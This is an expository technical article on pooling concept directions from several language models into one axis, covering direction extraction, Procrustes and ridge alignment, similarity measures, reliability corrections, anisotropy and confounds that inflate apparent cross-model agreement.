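# Pooling concept directions from many language models into one axis: how alignment and averaging can create apparent agreement

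## What a pooled concept axis is and how one is made

A pooled concept axis is a single vector that represents one concept, such as truthfulness, refusal or sadness, in several language models. To build one, researchers find a vector for the concept in each model, map the vectors into one coordinate system and combine them, usually by averaging. Researchers want such an axis because it could let them check a newly released model for deceptive answers without first collecting labelled examples for that model, and might also let them steer its behaviour. They also want to know whether models from different companies arrange truth and falsehood along the same direction, which would be a fact about language models in general. However, both the mapping and the averaging tend to raise the measured agreement between models, even where there was none.

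### Hidden states, layers and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the list. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the list after that layer. It is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, where $d$, the model's width, is the length of the list. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. To represent a whole text, researchers use either the hidden state of the last token or the average of the hidden states over all tokens.

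A concept direction is a vector in that space that points from texts without the concept towards texts with it. The usual recipe is to subtract one average from another. Let $P$ be a set of texts that show the concept, $N$ a set of texts that do not, and $h(x)$ the hidden state of text $x$ at the chosen layer. Then

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x).$$

If a model's activations had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) on true statements and (1, 1) on false ones, its truthfulness direction would be the difference, (2, 0).

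*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) applied this method to 1,036 concepts in six models, using 1,000 machine-written stories for each concept and another 1,000 for its opposite. The choice of opposite matters as much as the concept, because the subtraction keeps only what differs between the two sets. A different opposite would give a different vector under the same name. The paper's direction for "genuine goal pursuit", for example, comes from comparing stories about an agent who works towards the intended objective with stories about one who exploits the reward system for credit.

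A direction can be used for probing or steering. Probing projects a hidden state onto the direction, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model generates text, which pushes the output towards the concept.

Every concept direction also belongs to a particular layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked directions through the layers of individual models and found that they rotate considerably. In 15.4 per cent of concept-model pairs, the direction before the concept had formed was nearly perpendicular to the direction after it had settled.

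### Why directions from two models cannot be compared as they stand

The most obvious obstacle to pooling directions is that hidden states differ in width between models. Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096 entries and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so the angle between a direction from one and a direction from the other is undefined.

Equal widths do not help much, because the coordinates are close to arbitrary. If we rotate all the hidden states of the two-dimensional model above by 90 degrees, and rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to them to match, the model's outputs do not change. But its truthfulness direction changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and a naive comparison would show no relation between the original direction and the rotated one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a real model in this way,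 and its prediction error barely changed.

Training alone can produce a similar rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, that differ only in the random seed used in training. The rotation that best aligned one copy's hidden states with another's was as far from no rotation as a random one would be, to within 0.1 per cent. McCann also fitted a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks hidden states into separate features) on one copy and tested it on another. It did worse than a constant guess until McCann rotated the hidden states, after which it worked almost as well as on the original copy.

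A model's coordinates are not completely arbitrary, though. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another. On sentences not used for the pairing, the pairs had an average correlation of 0.27, which fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in all twelve pairs of models, so it is real, but it is far too small to justify comparing concept directions entry by entry. The rule in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) still holds: the cosine of two vectors is a meaningful angle only if both are in the same coordinate system.

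### The four steps

Suppose there are $M$ models, and model $m$ has width $d_m$ (written $d$ where the difference does not matter). Besides the texts that define the concept, the procedure needs $n$ paired inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, which are texts that every model processes. The hidden states of model $m$ on these texts form an $n \times d_m$ matrix $H_m$, and row $i$ corresponds to $x_i$ in every model.

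1. Extract. Choose a layer in each model and compute the concept direction $v_m$ there.
2. Map. Choose a shared space, often the hidden-state space of one of the models, which then serves as the reference model. Fit a matrix $W_m$ that brings model $m$'s hidden states on the paired inputs as close as possible to the reference model's, either by a rotation (the Procrustes map) or by an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large coefficients (the ridge map). Apply the same matrix to the concept direction and scale the result to length one: $u_m = W_m v_m / \lVert W_m v_m \rVert$.
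3. Pool. Combine the mapped directions into one, most simply as $a = \sum_m u_m \,/\, \lVert \sum_m u_m \rVert$. This is the pooled axis.
4. Test. Measure how well the $u_m$ agree, compare that with the chance level (the value the same procedure gives on unrelated data), and try $a$ on a model that did not help to build it.

Each step can be done in more than one way. The shared space need not be any model's own. For example, *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes every direction by its cosines with the hidden states of 300 fixed prompts. The paired inputs may include the texts that define the concept, and whether they do greatly affects what a high score means.

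### The same problem in translation

Machine translation researchers were fitting such maps in 2013. A word embedding is a fixed vector for a word, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, and embeddings learned separately from English and Spanish text have unrelated coordinate systems. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, fitted a linear map between the two on 5,000 word pairs, then translated other words by mapping their vectors and picking the nearest vector in the other language. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did this with a rotation and no dictionary. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2017), in *A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models*, observed that many of the methods developed by then optimise the same objective under different names. When concept directions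 are aligned, a model takes the place of a language, the paired inputs take the place of the bilingual dictionary, and the matching concept in the other model takes the place of a word's translation. Translations are easier to check, because anyone can look up whether *perro* means "dog", and can do so for a thousand test words. No dictionary lists which vector in Gemma corresponds to the truthfulness direction in Llama, and a study of concept axes may have ten concepts to test on, as Kim and Han's did.

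### Cosine, AUROC, precision at 1 and CKA

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. A random unit vector spreads its length over all $d$ coordinates, so each coordinate has a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as Elhage and colleagues note. The cosine between two random directions has the same typical size, because one can always rotate the coordinate system until one of them lies along a single coordinate. This gives 0.044 at $d = 512$ and 0.016 at $d = 4{,}096$. A cosine of 0.3 between two models' directions would be about nineteen times the chance value at $d = 4{,}096$, but that comparison alone is not enough to show that the models agree.

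After mapping, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is no longer the right chance level for the cosine, because the map is fitted to make the two models' hidden states match. Suppose the $n$ paired inputs are also the texts that define the concept, $n$ is no larger than $d$, and model A's hidden states on them are linearly independent. An unrestricted linear map $W$ can then send each of A's hidden states exactly onto its partner in B. Each model's concept direction is the same weighted sum of its hidden states, so $W$ also sends A's direction exactly onto B's, and the cosine is 1. It would be 1 even if B's hidden states were replaced with random numbers. Restricting the map to a rotation, adding a penalty or fitting it on a separate set of paired inputs weakens the effect, but none of these guarantees that the chance level returns to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

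Directions from real hidden states are hard to compare even before any mapping, because a few coordinates have very large values. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports raw cosines between a base model's direction and its successor's that range from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data was used, and leaves them uninterpreted.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two texts with the concept score 0.9 and 0.4 and two without it score 0.5 and 0.1, the text with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Two vectors can both have a high AUROC and still point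 in different directions. Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from only eight stories with a concept and eight without it, and these vectors separated new stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93. But two vectors for the same concept built from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47.

Precision at 1, a measure taken from the translation work, is the share of test items whose nearest neighbour after mapping is the correct match, so 330 correct out of 1,000 is 33 per cent. Mikolov and colleagues reached that figure from English to Spanish, and 53 per cent with much more text. Whether a score is good depends on the number of candidates. Random guessing would almost never succeed with their Spanish vocabulary of about 107,000 entries, but it would succeed one time in ten with ten concepts.

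CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares whole spaces and needs no map. For each model one draws up an $n \times n$ table of how similar every input is to every other, and CKA measures how well the two tables match. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who introduced it for comparing neural networks, give the linear version as

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H_B^{\top} H_A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_A^{\top} H_A \rVert_F \,\lVert H_B^{\top} H_B \rVert_F},$$

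where each column of $H_A$ and $H_B$ has mean zero and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either space, or stretching it evenly in all directions, changes nothing, and the widths may differ. If model A had a single dimension and gave three texts the values 1, 0 and −1, while model B gave them 1, 1 and −2, the CKA would be 3²/(2 × 6), or 0.75.

The chance level of CKA varies a lot between studies. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models using the vectors that most promote each of 1,456 words in the output. They found a CKA of 0.78 in late layers between models of different families, against 0.002 when they shuffled the words. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models trained on one language each and found 0.83 for English and Spanish, but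 0.26 after shuffling, so a CKA of 0.26 in that study would not be evidence of agreement. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA corrected so that unrelated data score zero on average, which probably accounts for much of the difference in chance level.

### Shared geometry, shared reading, shared steering

People use pooled axes to support three claims. The first is that the models share a geometry, meaning that they arrange the same inputs in roughly the same shape. The second is that a single axis, carried into each model, is enough to detect whether the concept is present. The third, and most ambitious, is that adding this axis to the hidden states changes behaviour in the same way in every model. Kim and Han offer evidence for each claim. They report, in the same order, a mean cosine of 0.79 between the directions of four model families, a mean AUROC of 0.95 when each of the four in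 turn was the unseen model, and a rise of up to 46 percentage points in how often an unseen model refused requests.

Similar overall geometry in two models is weak evidence that a particular concept has the same direction in both. Kornblith and colleagues point out that distances between hidden states depend mainly on the few directions along which the data vary most, and CKA gives those directions the most weight. A concept that accounts for a tiny share of the variation could therefore have quite different directions in two models with hardly any effect on the CKA score. For this reason, Murphy and Brostow ran a separate steering test, in which they rotated word vectors from one model into another. The rotation achieved 92 per cent of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map, but this figure doesn't show how well a borrowed vector steers compared with the model's own. Huang,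 Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, also used linear maps to transfer steering vectors between models, and found that vectors from smaller models could control larger ones.

The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the best direction for steering a model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three models, using maps fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. Steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand, and the maps may account for some of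 the loss, so this is only a tendency. The evidence from within single models is firmer. In each of the three, the direction that best detected truthfulness shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

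## Extracting a direction from each model

The concept direction that researchers apply a map to is an estimate, and its errors affect every later step. Errors that differ between models make the models look less alike than they are, while shared errors make them look more alike. Averaging the models does not remove the shared errors.

### Sampling noise and split-half reliability

A difference of means depends on which texts happened to be in the two sets. To find out how much, researchers split the texts at random into two halves, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine between the two directions. This cosine is the split-half reliability. Suppose unlimited texts would give the direction $v$, while a finite sample gives $v + e$, where the error $e$ has an average squared length of $s^2$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, $e$ is usually close to perpendicular to $v$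 and to the error of any independent sample. Two independent estimates therefore have a dot product of about $\lVert v\rVert^2$ and squared lengths of about $\lVert v\rVert^2 + s^2$, so their expected cosine is

$$r = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + s^2}.$$

Using $k$ times as many texts divides $s^2$ by $k$, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

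A split-half cosine describes directions built from half the texts, so one sets $k = 2$ to get the reliability of the full direction.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 between their eight-story vectors. From these, the formula predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, the same range they measured. For 250 stories it predicts about 0.95 to 0.96, but they measured 0.988 to 0.990. The gap is probably due to how they sampled the stories. In the smaller samples they drew the two sides independently, but in the larger ones they kept each story with the opposite story written from the same premise, so the premise cancels in the subtraction. This pairing reduced the noise about as much as using four times as many stories would have.

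### Correcting for attenuation

Sampling noise also lowers the cosine between two models' directions. If the errors in models A and B are independent, and the map comes from other texts, then

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

The correction for attenuation divides the observed cosine between two directions by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.6, even identical directions would have an observed cosine of only 0.6, so an observed cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

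Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied a correction of this kind across 14 models, computing a separate truth direction for each category of fact and comparing how the models arranged these directions. The arrangements were similar to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with a mean similarity of 0.798 after correction. The correction can also strengthen evidence that models differ. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in the prompt changed eight models' answers, question by question. On one benchmark, the correlations between models were close to zero. Reliabilities were at least 0.75, so noise could have shrunk these correlations by at most a quarter, which is too little to explain the result.

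Reliability can vary a lot within one study. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most vectors, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for the image vectors of emotions and spatial concepts in two of its three models. A split-half cosine of 0.45 implies a full-sample reliability of 0.62, so even a perfect match with a noiseless text vector would show a cosine of only 0.79. For the same reason, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between two directions with a ceiling computed from two halves of its patients, rather than with 1.

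Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether neighbouring concepts within one model are distinct. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the vector for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for empathy versus indifference. They built each concept's vector twice, from separate halves of 500 stories per side, and used the agreement between the halves to estimate the reliability of a vector built from the full set. They also compared different concepts across halves, so that shared noise could not raise the cosines. In all three models tested, the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the concept's estimated noise. Reliabilities were above 0.99, so correcting for noise would hardly change their comparisons between models, but the correction could matter more in most other studies, which have far fewer texts.

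A smaller study would produce much noisier vectors for some concepts than for others. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the 1,036 concepts by how well independent vectors for each one agreed, and the rankings from different models correlated at 0.94 on average. The vectors for truthfulness versus lying were among the slowest 5 per cent to stabilise in every model. A smaller study could therefore appear to show that models share a direction for leadership style but not for truthfulness, only because the truthfulness vectors were noisier.

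The correction is risky when reliability is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. With both reliabilities at 0.1, an observed cosine of 0.05 becomes 0.5. *Measured or Real?* (2026) therefore does not correct a correlation if either reliability fails a preset test.

It also goes wrong when the models read the same texts, as they usually do. If the texts with the concept happen to include more hospital stories, every model's direction tilts towards medicine, and the errors are no longer independent. Let $\kappa$ be the cosine between the two models' errors after mapping. Then

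$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_A r_B} + \kappa\sqrt{(1-r_A)(1-r_B)}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.6, a true cosine of 0.5 and $\kappa = 0.5$, the observed cosine is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The correction would still raise this to 0.83. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring two models of the same kind to see different observations, such as different captions of the same picture. For concept directions, this means building model A's direction from one half of the texts and model B's from the other.

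Kutlu also shows that CKA needs its own correction, because the Spearman–Brown formula understates the benefit of averaging for CKA unless the noise is spread over the same directions as the signal. Kutlu measured how well language models' representations of captions matched an image model's representations of the captioned scenes. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter language model before correction, but fell behind the Pythia family on one of the two datasets afterward.

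### Anisotropy

Hidden states tend to crowd into a few directions, a property called anisotropy, which makes unrelated texts look similar. Suppose a model represents two texts as (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, although they have opposite values in the only coordinate that varies. Centring them, which means subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

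*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured anisotropy in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by averaging the cosines between the hidden states of 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." The average ranged from 0.491 in Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, and was generally lower in larger models. A raw cosine of 0.9 would therefore be remarkable in Mistral 7B but not in Gemma-3 1B.

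An earlier paper, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), used the same kind of neutral-sentence baseline to judge emotion vectors. The baseline cosine was 0.808 in SmolLM2 and 0.686 in Llama-3.2-3B, while the emotion vectors had average cosines of 0.357 and 0.441 with one another. Jeong took these gaps to confirm genuine emotion structure. But Jeong had subtracted a neutral average from the emotion vectors and not from the neutral sentences, and that subtraction alone would lower the cosines substantially.

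A difference of means is partly protected against spurious similarity, because anything common to both sets of texts cancels. When raw states are compared, centring similarly removes what they have in common. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, found a cosine of 0.713 between an emotion classifier's representations of unrelated speech recordings, and centred the representations before comparing them.

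Centring doesn't remove the directions with the most variation, and concept vectors also concentrate in these. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that the 1,036 concept vectors effectively occupied only 10.3 dimensions, the largest of which separates pleasant from unpleasant concepts. This implies a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{10.3}$, or about 0.31, between two *different* concepts, against 0.016 for random directions. If one model's honesty direction were mapped perfectly into another such model, a cosine of 0.3 with that model's own honesty direction would be no better than a typical match with the wrong concept.

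Subtracting the same neutral average from several concepts makes the resulting directions more similar. If $a$, $b$ and $n$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, $a - n$ and $b - n$ have a cosine of about 0.5, because both contain $-n$. Scherbakov and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each concept's own opposite instead.

Jeong computed the cosine distances between 21 emotion vectors within each model, then the rank correlation of those distances between models. This method doesn't require mapping one model's vector space onto another's. Among the instruction-tuned versions of five model families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other models, including its own instruction-tuned version.

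Jeong tried to correct for this by subtracting an anisotropy-based baseline from each table and dividing by the table's standard deviation. This cannot work, because shifting and rescaling a table does not change its correlation with another table. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the entries, which stays the same, and the shift and scale cancel out of the formula for Pearson correlation. An effective correction would have to change the vectors before computing the cosines, for example by removing their dominant directions, but Jeong did not test one. Jeong recommends reporting each model's anisotropy and treating comparisons as unreliable when it exceeds about 0.95.

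Little evidence supports that threshold. The instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B has an anisotropy of 0.982 but still reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the other five families. The base version also became numerically unstable in its deeper layers, and Jeong could not tell how much of its anisotropy came from rounding.

### Confounds that every model shares

Comparing vectors from random halves of the texts cannot reveal a flaw that all the texts share. Scherbakov and colleagues used two language models as writers for their stories. Vectors from random halves had a cosine of at least 0.994, but vectors from the two writers' stories had a cosine of only about 0.87. Each set had about 500 stories per side, so most of the difference must come from the writers' habits. By the formula above, if a study used a single writer, that writer's habits alone could raise the cosine between any two models'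 vectors by up to 0.13.

The stories' vocabulary is another possible source of agreement. A classifier using only words and word pairs, with no language model, separated the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. To test how much the vectors depended on vocabulary, the team replaced the 60 words most indicative of each of ten concepts with neutral nouns and extracted the vectors again from Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the other two had 0.91 and 0.78. The vectors therefore do not depend on a handful of words, but 60 words are a small part of a vocabulary, and the remaining words may still indicate the concept.

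In all three models, the difference between a story and its opposite shifted recognisably when the pair was in Mandarin, and the shift was clearest for largely the same concepts in each model. In Qwen3-8B, the shift was only 9 to 12 per cent as long as the concept vector, so it matters little in a mixture of five languages. It would matter more if one side of the contrast contained more Mandarin than the other.

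Kuli measured a shared confound in Moshi, a speech model. Ten speakers had recorded sentences in four emotions and in a neutral voice, and Kuli computed a direction for each emotion by subtracting the neutral average from that emotion's average. When Kuli compared directions built from different speakers, the similarity between emotions fell by about a third. Kuli attributes the fall to the speakers' identities.

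Some of the drop in similarity is probably sampling noise, because five speakers give a less reliable direction than ten. Across separate groups of speakers, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, and the happy direction had a cosine of 0.60 with itself. If the surprise direction is about as reliable as the other two, correcting for attenuation puts the true cosine between angry and surprise above 0.9. Kuli's result shows that shared speakers inflate similarity, but the emotions may be nearly as alike as they first seemed. Anger and surprise were also hard to tell apart in steering, since pushing Moshi towards either one made it sound happy more than anything else.

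Leaving out the full stop at the end of a sentence can also make models appear to share a simple truth direction. Vicidomini compared true and false sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and read the hidden state at the last token. A full stop gives both sentences the same last token. Without it, the last token is the word that differs, so the direction partly records which word it was. Removing the full stop raised the average AUROC across six models from 0.500 to 0.534 at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything. It also reduced the advantage of a full probe over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016, which made truth look almost one-dimensional in every model.

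Negation causes a similar problem. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found that a truth direction extracted from affirmative sentences scored an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, meaning it usually ranked false negated sentences above true ones. If every model's direction came from affirmative sentences, the directions could agree closely and still produce an axis that fails on negated sentences.

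Chat formatting is a confound in comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models normally receive prompts in a chat template, which marks turns with special tokens, while base models receive plain text. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) subtracted the base model's hidden states from the instruction-tuned model's on harmful requests, in three model families. When each model received its usual format, the difference seemed to occupy 2.0 to 3.9 times as many dimensions as when both received the template.

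Even with matched templates, the main direction of the change had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction. When Nakamura also subtracted the average change on harmless requests, which removes whatever tuning does to all prompts, the cosine rose to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma. Part of this rise follows from the method, because Nakamura defines the refusal direction as the tuned model's average on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, and the final subtraction contains that same difference. Still, the result shows that matching the template and subtracting a control remove different errors, so a study may need both.

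### Extraction method and numerical precision

Two teams can extract the same concept from the same model and still get different directions. Jeong obtained emotion vectors from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, by having the models read prepared passages and by having them write stories. The rank correlation between the two resulting tables of distances was only 0.09 in Mistral and 0.36 in Llama. Jeong also compared models with 16-bit weights to versions compressed to 8 bits, and found correlations of 0.22 and 0.53.

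These figures probably overstate the effect of precision. Each version's vectors came from stories it had generated itself, so the texts could change along with the precision. Jeong also generated ten stories from each of five templates by always choosing the most likely next word, which produces the same story every time from the same prompt. There may therefore have been only five distinct stories per emotion. In the data of Scherbakov and colleagues, eight stories were too few for a stable direction. A fair test of precision would run both versions on the same texts. Jeong also reports correlations of 0.02 to 0.03 after changing eight settings of the story-generation method, but the text and a figure caption conflict on whether precision changed as well.

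The prompt format has a smaller effect when both sides of the contrast use the same one. Across five formats and three models, Scherbakov and colleagues found average cosines from about 0.90 to 0.98 between vectors for the same concept. The concepts that moved most were largely the same in every model, and many concerned the style of a response, such as verbosity. The software used to read out the hidden states hardly matters. Jeong extracted the same vectors with two common libraries and got a cosine of 0.999998 between the results.

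Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a low cosine between the directions from two recipes does not mean that one recipe has failed. If researchers use one recipe for Llama and another for Gemma, they may find disagreement that comes from the recipes rather than the models.

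### Checks before mapping

Researchers can catch most of these errors before fitting a map.

1. Use one recipe, one prompt format and one numerical precision for all models, and the same format on both sides of each contrast. Extract a few directions again in a second format to see how far they move.
2. Compute split-half reliability twice, once with random halves and once with halves that have different writers, sources, topics or speakers. If the second value is much lower, the texts contain a confound. Set a minimum reliability in advance and leave out the concepts that miss it.
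3. Build the two models' directions from different halves of the texts, then from the same half. Both comparisons use equally many texts, so any extra agreement in the second comes from shared errors.
4. Try to separate the two sets of texts with a classifier that sees only words, and with a direction from the embedding layer. If either succeeds, agreement between models may reflect vocabulary.
5. Report anisotropy before and after centring, along with the typical cosine between different concepts in each model. The second figure gives a more realistic standard for a cross-model cosine than $1/\sqrt{d}$.
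6. Set aside texts for choosing the layer, because picking the best of thirty layers on the test texts inflates the score.

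## Fitting a map between two models by rotation or by ridge regression

Researchers usually transfer a concept direction from one model to another with a rotation or a ridge map, fitted on paired inputs. In the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) covers fourteen methods of aligning models and argues that all of them work by using information about which items in the two models mean the same thing. But rotations and ridge maps can both make unrelated models look alike, because a rotation fits noise when there are too few texts, and ridge regression can send unrelated directions into the same few dimensions.

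### What goes wrong without a map

McCann moved sparse autoencoders between copies of Pythia-70m, and the results show that a difference in coordinates can hide much of the similarity between models. A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns a hidden state into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the state by adding up one vector per feature, scaled by that feature's strength. The usual score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average state, and negative for anything worse. On the other copies, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers without rotation, and from 0.85 to 0.99 with one rotation for each pair of copies at each layer. A tiny model trained to match brackets showed the same pattern.

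A good reconstruction does not prove that individual features correspond. In the bracket model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a rotation could restore the score merely by lining up the directions with the most variance. McCann's feature-by-feature test is more informative. A feature's strength in one Pythia copy correlated with its strength in another at an average of 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after, so the rotation recovers a real but partial correspondence.

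McCann also reports a puzzling average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between the matched decoder vectors of two copies, without any rotation. McCann treats this as a warning against a popular measure of shared features, since the encoders failed completely on the same pairs. But if the two coordinate systems differ by a random rotation, the decoder vectors should not match either. The best match among 4,096 random vectors in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.16. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random values and their decoders changed little during training, in which case the cosine measures the shared starting point.

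Copies of one model are also easier to align than models from different companies. *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a blog post on the same experiment, says the result is untested on models with more than 10 billion parameters. It also says that one pair of large models whose reconstruction did not improve after rotation would refute the account.

### The Procrustes rotation

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the hidden states of models A and B on $n$ paired inputs, with one row per text and the average row subtracted from each matrix. Assume for now that both models have width $d$. The Procrustes map is the orthogonal matrix $R$, meaning one that preserves all lengths and angles, that minimises

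$$\lVert XR^{\top}-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R\,X^{\top}Y),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms do not depend on $R$, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible.

Let $C=Y^{\top}X$, which is the cross-covariance of the two models apart from a factor of $1/n$. Its singular value decomposition is $C=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, the singular values. Substituting this gives

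$$\mathrm{tr}(R\,X^{\top}Y)=\mathrm{tr}(U^{\top}RV\,\Sigma)=\sum_j \sigma_j Z_{jj},\qquad Z=U^{\top}RV.$$

$Z$ is orthogonal too, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry is 1, which makes $Z$ the identity matrix and gives

$$R=UV^{\top}.$$

The decomposition finds pairs of directions, one in each model, that vary together. The rotation maps each direction to its partner, regardless of how strongly the two vary together.

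For example, suppose model A places four texts at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and model B's states are the same points turned by 90 degrees. Then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&-8\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 8 and 2. Setting both to 1 turns $C$ into the exact quarter-turn.

The same formula works if the models' widths differ, but the result is no longer a full rotation. For example, a map from Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions to Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 sends at least 512 independent directions to zero.

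### How well a rotation fits noise

A standard measure of fit is

$$s=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values. This is the cosine between the rotated states of A and the states of B, with each matrix treated as one long vector. It equals 1 when the rotation is perfect up to an overall scale.

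Suppose the entries of $X$ and $Y$ are all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so that the two "models" have nothing in common. Both Frobenius norms are about $\sqrt{nd}$, so their product is about $nd$.

If $n$ is far larger than $d$, each entry of $X^{\top}Y$ is a sum of $n$ independent products and has a typical size of $\sqrt n$. The whole matrix behaves like $\sqrt n$ times a $d\times d$ matrix of standard normal numbers. The singular values of such a matrix average $\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt d$, or about $0.85\sqrt d$, and there are $d$ of them. Therefore

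$$s\approx\frac{\sqrt n\cdot 0.85\,d^{3/2}}{nd}=0.85\sqrt{d/n}.$$

If $n$ is far smaller than $d$, the rows of $X$ are almost perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length, and so are the rows of $Y$. A rotation can map any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other such set, so $s$ approaches 1.

| Texts per dimension ($n/d$) | Fit between unrelated clouds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
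| 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

For a model 4,096 wide, ten texts per dimension means about 41,000 texts.

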